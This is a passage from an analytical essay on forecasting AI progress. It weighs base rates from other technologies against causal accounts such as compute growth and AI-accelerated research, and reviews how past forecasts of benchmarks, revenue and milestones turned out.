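All these records favour technologies that survived. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten consecutive years of data, which excludes any technology that did well for five years and then disappeared. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement over their full records, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster partway through one of those records wouldn't have known to drop that technology. These exclusions probably make improvement look more durable than it is.

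Famous trends are an even more skewed sample, including Moore's law, which Sarma and colleagues cite as a case where extrapolation did reasonably well.

The 53 technologies are also not fully independent cases. Of these, 39 are chemicals or metals, and much of the chemical data comes from one book published in 1972, just before the oil shock of 1973. None of these 39 fell in cost by more than about 12% a year. Only five technologies improved by 30% a year or more: transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. Three of those are computer parts, whose makers shared customers and methods. The measured base rate for fast trends therefore comes from five records, each 13 to 38 years long.

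Finally, most of these trends measure cost, and a transistor can get cheaper without becoming more capable. Nagy and colleagues included a technology only if its unit, such as a kilowatt-hour or a tonne, stayed the same. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) shows how hard that condition is to meet for AI. It began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones, which failed because benchmark revisions changed the scale, testing methods varied, and many of the results came from a few sources.

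### One-year and five-year forecasts for AI

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the price of a million input tokens fell from $60 for GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. That is about 75% a year, faster than for any of the 53 technologies, and the later model is also much better. But prices can fall because companies accept lower profits, and lower prices don't show that models will learn to do new tasks.

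Few studies test whether a forecasting method would have predicted past gains in AI capability. Ho and colleagues report that extending their index from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated later progress. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-curve to METR's data and calls a plateau a highly plausible alternative to exponential growth, but it tests the curve only on the data used to fit it. Astral Codex Ten appears to describe the same forecast and reports that the next model released exceeded its prediction.

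S-curve forecasts are uncertain even with good data. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) built a forecasting method from 120 mature technologies. Its 90% range for the world's solar output in 2050 runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a 16-fold difference. Their institute, INET Oxford, now plans to study the spread and performance of AI as well.

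In the meantime, a forecaster can borrow the random-walk formula. Among the five fast technologies, *K* was between about half of a typical year's progress and all of it. The table uses the low end, and gives the range that should contain the result about two times in three:

| METR data used | Growth over one year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 (seven yearly changes, 3.6x a year) | 3.6x (1.8x to 7.2x) | 640x (96x to 4,200x) |
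| Since 2023 (three yearly changes, 6.9x a year) | 6.9x (2.3x to 21x) | 16,000x (460x to 530,000x) |

These ranges would be too wide if AI progress is steadier than chip progress was, and too narrow if *K* is larger. They also don't account for a sudden stop like the one in aircraft speed. Accounting for the relationship between neighbouring years hardly changes the one-year ranges but makes the five-year ranges about a quarter wider on a log scale.

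The records support a forecast that growth will continue over the next year, but the forecast could be off by a factor of a few. They give less support to a forecast that growth will match METR's latest estimate of 10x. The chance of that is about 37% based on data since 2023 and 7% based on data since 2019, though the 7% figure would be higher if some of the recent fast growth carried over.

The two central forecasts for five years ahead differ by a factor of 25. Starting from a 40-hour horizon, one reaches about 13 years of full-time work and the other about 310. Neither allows for damping, and by Lindy's law the chance that the trend ends within that time is roughly 40% to 65%. A forecaster can reasonably expect much longer horizons in five years, but nothing in the history of other technologies justifies naming a single figure or the year AI will reach it.

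## Using the causes of progress to judge whether it will continue

A forecaster who extrapolated the trend in airspeed records in 1976 would have been badly wrong, but one who knew how few buyers wanted faster aircraft might have done better. AI forecasters can similarly extrapolate the inputs to progress instead of benchmark scores, and then estimate how much capability those inputs will produce.

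Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is the easiest input to count. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability developers get from each unit of compute. Reinforcement learning is a part of training that can take a growing share of the compute. Better algorithms come from research labour, which is now done by AI systems as well as people.

Cotra defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by "compute multipliers", the algorithmic improvements that make each calculation worth more:

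*E* = *A* × *C*,

where *C* is training compute and *A* is algorithmic efficiency. Yearly growth factors multiply, so on a log scale the growth rates add.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute has grown 5x a year since 2020. If algorithms also improved 3x a year (an illustrative figure), effective compute would grow 15x a year. If compute growth then fell to 3x, effective compute would still grow 9x a year, which is only 19% slower on a log scale. If each tenfold increase in effective compute added the same number of points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, the index would rise about 11 points a year instead of its recent 14.

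Growth in compute is a weak basis for predicting growth in capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose 6 points a year for models without reasoning and has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, but Epoch gives a single rate of compute growth for the whole period since 2020. A forecaster who relied only on compute would have missed the speed-up.

### Tasks that AI can't do yet

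In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) accepts that extending past performance often works for tasks AI can already do a little. Erdil argues that it misleads for tasks AI can't do at all, because there is no trend to extend and forecasters end up imagining a better version of current systems. In a 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne expected computers to do well where a programmer could specify the procedure. Later in the decade, others described AI as a cheap source of predictions. A 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do included neither programming nor mathematics, two of the abilities that stood out by 2025.

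Erdil suggests starting from the resources a task needs, using the human brain as proof that the task is possible. The brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a 30-year-old has lived about a billion seconds, so 10²⁴ operations of training should be enough. Leading models passed that total around 2023, so they lack only a good enough algorithm. Evolution used at most about 10⁴⁵ operations to find one, and AI developers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰. If the amount required is equally likely to fall anywhere between the developers' total and evolution's on a log scale, a further thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 powers of ten. Erdil puts the chance of success at about 20%, then halves it in case the model is wrong, leaving a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, but thinks the true chance is higher because developers can make up for a worse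 algorithm with more computation.

A reader could reasonably give the 10% little weight, because the argument does not establish the ceiling very well, and with a ceiling of 10⁴⁰ the 20% becomes 30%. The warning about tasks near zero is much stronger. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41% in 13 months, which would have taken more than 15 years at 2.5 points a year.

But Erdil chose the examples from abilities that AI had already gained. AI researchers in the 1950s and 1960s also expected abilities that no machine yet had, and some of those took decades to arrive. None of the AI-designed evaluations that METR's staff scored in November 2026 was useful, a result compatible with success next year or with ten more years of failure. Erdil's argument is more a reason to widen the range of forecast dates for such tasks, in both directions, than a reason to expect success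 sooner.

### Reinforcement learning as a one-time catch-up

A developer that spends very little on reinforcement learning can increase that spending much faster than its total budget, but only for a while. Suppose total training compute grows 5x a year, and reinforcement learning starts at 1% of it and grows 25x a year. Its share is 5% after one year and 25% after two. After three it would be 125%, which is impossible, so its growth has to fall back towards 5x. If capability follows the logarithm of reinforcement-learning compute, a fall from 25x to 5x will halve the annual gains on the tasks that reinforcement learning improves.

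In early 2026, the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* made this case. It estimated that METR's horizon was doubling about every 3.5 months and described it as doubtful that reinforcement learning could keep scaling so fast for much more than another year. Its best guess was that progress would slow during 2026 and return fully to seven-month doublings in 2027. Models would still keep their earlier gains, since two years at the faster rate leave horizons about ten times as long as two years at the slower one.

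The expected slowdown had not appeared by November, when METR estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months. In the post, the author had also said that AI might speed up research inside the companies, but guessed that doubling its pace would take models with horizons of around six months, which might arrive in early 2028. In the autumn of 2026, METR estimated that the pace at Anthropic had already doubled, when the best public models had horizons of about a working week.

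The mechanism could still be right, since the forecast runs to the end of 2027. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of notes on the same forum, dprkay (2026) suspects that reinforcement learning's share of training compute is now too large to double again. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning is harder to use when success can't be defined exactly or takes a long time to judge, as when a researcher decides what to study next. Such work has probably gained less from the catch-up and would lose less when it ends.

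### Money, chips and power

Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5x a year and that a dollar spent on chips buys 49% more performance each year, which together give roughly 5x annual growth in training compute. If costs keep rising 3.5x a year, a developer that spends $1 billion on a training run now would spend $43 billion on one in three years.

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023. The leading developers have increased their compute faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, a 20% share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches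 roughly 80% within five. For their compute to keep quadrupling after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from around $1 trillion. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically.

Longer training runs have also helped, but they may stop helping sooner. According to Epoch AI, training time for leading models has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020, and runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, developers would reach that limit around 2027 (90% interval: 2025 to 2029). Annual growth in training compute would then drop from 5x to about 3.6x, unless developers train on more chips at once.

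None of this implies a sudden stop. Epoch points out that even if spending stayed flat, the stock of chips would keep growing for years, and the chips would keep improving. A one-gigawatt data centre, which draws about as much power as a million American homes, takes around two years to build, so a forecaster can see much of next year's capacity under construction. Spending was also still growing in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter, growing 4x a year, compared with 3x for OpenAI. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025, and at an annualised rate of 8x in 2026 up to the time of writing.

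Algorithmic progress can slow even if growth in compute doesn't, because researchers find the easy ideas first. Suppose each improvement takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. If research effort also grows by half every year, improvements arrive once a year. If effort stops growing, the next one takes 18 months and the one after that takes 27. Keeping a steady pace therefore requires more and more researchers, or automation of their work.

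### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that AI has begun to do that work comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) collects the figures:

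| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2x, though 1.3x or 3x would not have surprised it |
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, main analysis | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| The same index under other reasonable analyses | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4x |

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that the METR team was not unanimous. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well, so the third row is a better guide to how strong a conclusion the benchmark evidence supports. METR also notes that Anthropic may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it is.

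The public record shows less evidence of acceleration. Epoch's index has no recent bend at the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that Anthropic's public models alone would fit a single jump at the release of its larger Mythos model, with no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models in METR's data make that explanation hard to defend. When dprkay refitted the chart with both a jump and a new slope, the slope was still 1.6 to 1.7 times as steep as before. This seems to me the kind of check that matters here, and it shows that the jump accounts for part of the acceleration but leaves a good deal unexplained.

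METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other factors played a larger part in late 2025. One researcher it interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest of these other factors. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a post by the AI Futures Project, put the AI-driven part at 1.7x, which accounts for about 80% of the rise from 1x to 1.9x.

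Outsiders can't check most of this. METR says Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The doubled pace is supported by a published index, though with a wide range. For the 80% figure, readers have little except METR's judgment, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about it.

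### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra points out that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Compute growth hasn't changed, so better algorithms have to supply the whole of the increase. If *a* and *c* are the old yearly growth rates of algorithms and compute on a log scale, and algorithmic progress becomes *r* times as fast, then

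*ra* + *c* = 2(*a* + *c*), so *r* = 2 + *c*/*a*.

*r* is 3 if algorithms and compute used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if algorithms contributed twice as much as compute. Cotra estimates that it is 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra uses a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs, in which the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to

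*L*ˢ × *K*¹⁻ˢ,

where *L* is research labour, *K* is compute for experiments and *s* is the weight on labour. If *K* stays on its old path, making progress *r* times as fast takes *r*^(1/*s*) times the labour. With equal weights, *s* is 0.5 and the labour has to rise by the square of *r*, or 4 to 9 times. The answer depends heavily on that choice:

| Weight on labour | Labour needed for 2x faster algorithms | Labour needed for 3x faster algorithms |
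|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7x | 4.8x |
| 0.5 (Cotra's assumption) | 4x | 9x |
| 0.3 | 10x | 39x |

Those figures are for the start of the speed-up. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, so Cotra guesses that the boost needed by November 2026 was about 10x. She means it would be as if each researcher had ten working days for every calendar day, rather than a team of ten.

Anthropic's staff reported a boost of about 12x, which Cotra calls a surprisingly good match. The figure came from informal emoji polls on Slack, and Brinsa reports that METR treated it as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already found that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing. Since the table runs from under 3x to 39x, a 12x report would have seemed to match several different assumptions.

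Other records suggest a large increase in activity without showing how much of it is useful research. Anthropic calculated that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but called that "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, AI agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Human attention had become the bottleneck, and even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

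AI labour can run into limits of its own. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at public prices, was doubling about every month. dprkay read OpenAI's chart as showing that a researcher near the top of the range was using $7,500 worth a day in mid-August. A year of monthly doublings would bring that to $31 million a day, or $3 million if the real cost is a tenth of the public price. Spending has to stop doubling every month well before that year ends, although cheaper models could let the useful work keep growing after spending levels off.

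### Where the feedback loop could break

Better AI might do more AI research, which would in turn produce better AI. Cotra's "naive extrapolation" to superintelligence within a year assumes that this loop keeps strengthening. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three stages and asks whether it would speed up even if compute stayed fixed.

In the first stage, more capable models supply more research labour. Davidson thinks METR's findings show that this link is much stronger than it had seemed, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in labour.

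In the second, more labour has to produce more total research effort, but the need to run experiments may limit this. Some economists hold that research goes only as fast as its scarcest input. A doubled pace without faster compute growth is evidence against the strict version of that view, but compute could still become the constraint once labour has grown further. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, in which case researchers couldn't find or use them until training runs grew. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

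In the third stage, the extra effort has to produce more capability, and this link weakens as new ideas become harder to find. Davidson has become only a little more optimistic about this stage.

Small changes in assumptions can determine whether the loop speeds progress up or slows it down. Suppose each gain in capability doubles research labour. If compute is fixed and labour and compute have equal weights, total effort rises by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. If the next gain of the same size needs 1.3 times as much effort, it takes 8% less time than the last, and progress accelerates. If it needs 1.5 times as much, it takes 6% longer, and progress slows. But if labour has a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.5, effort rises by a factor of only 1.23, so even a gain that needs 1.3 times as much effort takes about 6% longer. METR's data can't distinguish between assumptions this close together.

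Davidson concludes that the report is real evidence for accelerating progress but that it "could go either way". Lifland and colleagues are more confident, and expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. Davidson agrees that full automation of AI research now looks closer than it did, but disagrees with them about what follows. Even if the loop turns out to be weak, Davidson expects automation to make progress two to three times as fast, which would be a large but not runaway change in the trend.

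### When a causal account should outweigh a base rate

Recent forecasts based on the causes of progress have not done well. The LessWrong author had a sensible mechanism but expected a slowdown that didn't come in 2026. The AI Futures Project had a detailed model of AI research, but less than three months before METR's report, even the model's most aggressive version put the chance of a 1.7x AI-driven speed-up by November at under 4%. Over the same year, extending METR's line from January would have given a forecast that was about right.

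That is a small sample, and all of it comes from one unusual year. Still, these forecasters mostly identified the right causes but misjudged their size or timing, which a one-year forecast needs to get right. For the coming year, I think the trend is the better starting point, or at least the one with fewer places to go wrong, and causes should adjust it only modestly. If horizons follow effective compute, the compute slowdown in the earlier example would cut a forecast of 6.9x growth in METR's horizon to 4.8x, which is well inside the range of 2.3x to 21x suggested by the history of other fast technologies. Over five years, the same slowdown would cut the forecast from 16,000x to about 2,500x, and a forecaster who ignored it would be omitting something she could partly foresee.

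A causal account deserves more weight than the base rate when it identifies a mathematical limit, such as a share of compute that can't exceed 100%. It also deserves more weight when the cause is new, because past cases don't include it. AI that does a large part of AI research is a new cause, and the records of solar panels and transistors don't show how that feedback loop would behave. But a new cause has no track record, so it is a stronger reason to widen the range of a forecast than to predict faster progress.

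The programmer has an easier version of the problem because she can look at what changed. If much of her gain came from switching to a harness that runs her tests, she can't make that switch again, so she shouldn't expect that part of the gain to recur, whatever the base rate for coding benchmarks.

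## How past forecasts of AI progress turned out

The AI Futures Project is one of many forecasters that have misjudged the pace of AI progress. Since 2022, several groups have published forecasts for specific dates and then scored them. Most of the forecasts about AI itself were too low, but the errors differed considerably between benchmark scores, company revenue and the wider economy.

### Benchmark scores

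In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a four-month contest on threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, who had done well on short-term questions in earlier tournaments, and 89 experts (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The forecasters argued in teams, and the organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive reasoning. Forecasting closed on October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

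When 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* listed the chance that each group had given to what happened:

| What happened | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
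| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The AI experts did better, but few took part, and only nine answered the tournament's question about when advanced AI would arrive.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of current trends. These rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation either.

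Forecasts for 2025 came much closer. AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, collected predictions from 421 people between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025, according to Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*. OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through, so some respondents started from much higher scores than others. Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the results:

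| Benchmark | Best score before o3 | Best score after o3 | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |

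The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect, but some luck was probably involved, because it combines predictions from people who expected a jump from 2% with predictions from people who expected a smaller rise from 24%.

On Cybench, the forecast was 20 points too low. Some respondents reasoned that the benchmark was hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because these might suggest that their models were dangerous. On SWE-bench, the forecast was about 7 points too high. Several people expected scores to rise quickly towards the maximum, as they often do once models start to make progress on a benchmark. The Cybench error was larger in points, but both forecasts were wrong about the size of the gain by a factor of about 1.75. On Cybench, the forecast rise was 27 points and the actual rise was 47. On SWE-bench, the forecast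 rise from o3's score was about 16 points and the actual rise was about 9.

Half of these respondents, who were not typical members of the public, expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people. But respondents who gave later dates predicted benchmark results about as accurately, so a good forecast for next year is weak evidence that someone is right about the next decade. In the 2022 tournament, too, short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with views about long-term risks.

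A year later, forecasters underestimated progress again. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews forecasts he made in August 2025 for a panel of experts and other forecasters. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel on both benchmarks.

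Todd did better on METR's 80% time horizon. Most forecasters expected it to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but models reached that in April. Todd had forecast six hours, which still looked about right in October.

Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* describes how Cotra revised a forecast for the end of 2026. In mid-January, the best model had a 50% horizon of about five hours, and METR's long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent growth seemed faster, Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra raised the year-end guess to more than 100 hours.

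In November, METR estimated the time horizon of the best public models at about 40 hours, or a working week. The comparison with Cotra's forecasts is rough, because METR had changed its tasks by then and Cotra had warned that horizons might become too long to measure. Taken at face value, the result was 1.7 times the forecast Cotra abandoned and less than half of the one that replaced it. It was also at the edge of the original range, and one result in five should fall at or beyond the edge.

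### A mathematical proof expected in 2054

The least accurate forecast was for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which the median answer was around 2054.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed, and is one of the Millennium problems. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checkers had confirmed it. In September, OpenAI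 had released a solution to another Millennium problem, about the equations of fluid flow.

The median was 28 years too late, but a forecast with a distant median can be less unusual than it looks. If the chance of success had been the same every year, a median of 2054 would imply a chance of about 4.5% by the end of 2026 and 7% by the end of 2027. Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, also gave 7% by the end of 2027, and calls that figure "woefully off".

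Such dates also depend on how the question is worded. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel Todd had joined, gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires that an AI work independently and that the solution be published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Alpöge's proof counts under the panel's wording but not under Metaculus's, because he worked on it with Claude and released it as code.

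Forecasters can contradict themselves when a question's wording changes. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected "advanced AI", defined as passing a set of four tests, by 2060. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a 13% chance to AI that could cheaply replace human labour by 2070. About 26% of them thought there was at least a 50% chance of such AI by 2070, yet 38% agreed that "AGI" would arrive within 50 years, a deadline only two years later.

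### Revenue and the wider economy

The 421 people who came close on most benchmarks expected only about half the revenue that AI companies went on to earn. Other groups were also too low:

| Annualised revenue | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 (AI Digest survey) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Largest AI company, September 2026 (*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025) | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
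| OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Leading AI companies, end of 2026 (Todd) | $225 billion | Not yet known |

Part of the survey's error came from an outdated starting figure. Respondents were given a revenue total of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by the end of that year the companies were earning about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, when it actually grew by a factor of 4.8. Even tripling the correct starting figure would therefore have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion, which was too low.

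Forecasts about the whole economy have held up better. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and he finds none. This is a much easier test than FrontierMath, since a forecast that GDP growth and unemployment will stay near their usual levels is right in most years. Most of the panel slightly underestimated AI use at work, expecting AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was 5.7%.

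The median respondent to AI Digest's survey overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, predicting 2% when the figure was about 0.6%. The same respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI did raise it.

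### Forecasts that were too fast

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might automate AI research and reach superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were later, so they thought progress would probably be slower than in the scenario.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened by February 2026. They found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, so in the ten months since publication the world had covered about six and a half months of the scenario. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

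SWE-bench Verified was one of the slowest measures. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion compared with the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they originally published, which contained an error.

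The estimated pace has since risen. A note added in July to the February post put it at about 75%, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a range of 70% to 90% in August. For that update the group had dropped its older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which may explain some of the rise. By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the speed-up in AI progress caused by AI itself was five months ahead of the scenario, after being behind it in February.

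Company leaders' predictions have a reputation for hype. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September and marked four as missed. Three of the four came from company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk of xAI that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

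Todd judges the leaders more kindly, finding that things they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. The two verdicts are compatible because the ledger doesn't distinguish between a prediction that comes true a year late and one that never comes true. Altman's miss is also debatable. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that coding agents did become much more autonomous in 2025, while general assistants that book trips or order food struggled to find users. The leaders' most important prediction isn't due yet. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted human-level AI within five years.

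### What went wrong

Todd blames two mistakes for most of his early errors. In early 2025, he didn't know whether the faster trend that had begun in 2024 would last or whether progress would return to its earlier rate, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the two. Suppose the time horizon doubled every seven months on the old trend and every four on the new one. A forecaster who averages the two growth rates would expect it to grow 5.1x in a year. If the new trend holds, it will grow 8x, and after two years her forecast will be too low by a factor of 2.4.

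Choosing a forecast between the two trends wasn't obviously a mistake at the time. If both trends seemed equally likely, the middle was a sensible central guess, and damping a fast trend usually helps with other kinds of data. But neither trend implied that outcome. Todd could have given two forecasts and a probability for each, which would have shown readers how much depended on which trend continued. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours came from a similar compromise, and METR's faster trend would have given about 35 hours.

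Todd also misread low scores. On a benchmark where progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. After the rise from 2% to 4%, adding two points per step gives a forecast of 10% after three more steps, while doubling gives 32%. The doubling has to stop as scores approach 100%, but by then the forecast from adding two points is already far too low. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

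Overconfidence is a separate problem, and it affects people who expect very little from AI as well as those who expect a lot. In late 2024, the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For many of them, he asked for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer. Carlini (2025) plotted the ranges for one question, which was what share of human competitors the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. Whatever the answer turns out to be, at least half of the ranges will exclude it.

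Carlini found that readers' ranges were too narrow on every question, and he could tell before he knew any of the answers. Some readers' upper limit for the programming contest was below the level that AI had probably reached when they answered. Others were 90% sure that the most valuable AI companies would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. A shared surprise can make a well-calibrated group miss one question, but it doesn't explain ranges that are too narrow on all of them.

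### Whether to raise every forecast

Because so many past forecasts were too low, readers may be tempted to raise all the current ones. For instance, if outcomes have typically been twice what forecasters expected, a reader might double the next forecast.

The misses are not fully independent. MATH, the Mathematical Olympiad, FrontierMath and the Millennium problems all involve mathematics, and AI improved at all of them partly because companies began training reasoning models. The forecasters are also connected. Lifland helped write both *AI 2027* and the AI Digest survey, Cotra came third in that survey, and Kokotajlo says he partly defers to other researchers when he sets the numbers in his model. Under the formula for effective sample size, ten misses with an average correlation of 0.7 count as about 1.4 independent ones.

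The forecasters in the 2022 tournament who underestimated AI progress greatly overestimated progress in climate technology, so the misses on AI don't show that forecasters underestimate new technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be far cheaper than it was.

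The choice of questions also affects the record. People write forecasting questions about benchmarks that can be scored automatically, and AI has improved fastest on that kind of work. AI Forecast Ledger instead covers the most prominent predictions, and a reader who relied on its record of one correct prediction in five would lower every forecast.

Reviewing forecasts before their deadline adds another bias, because those that were too low can be identified sooner than those that were too high. In October, Todd reviewed his forecasts for the end of 2026. Any that AI had already passed were clearly too low, but any it hadn't yet reached could still come true. He thinks his revenue forecast of $225 billion may prove too optimistic, but it couldn't yet be counted as too high. Questions about when something will happen have the same problem. The tournament could score its Olympiad question in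 2025 because AI had won gold by then. If AI had still been failing, predictions of 2027 or 2030 could still have come true.

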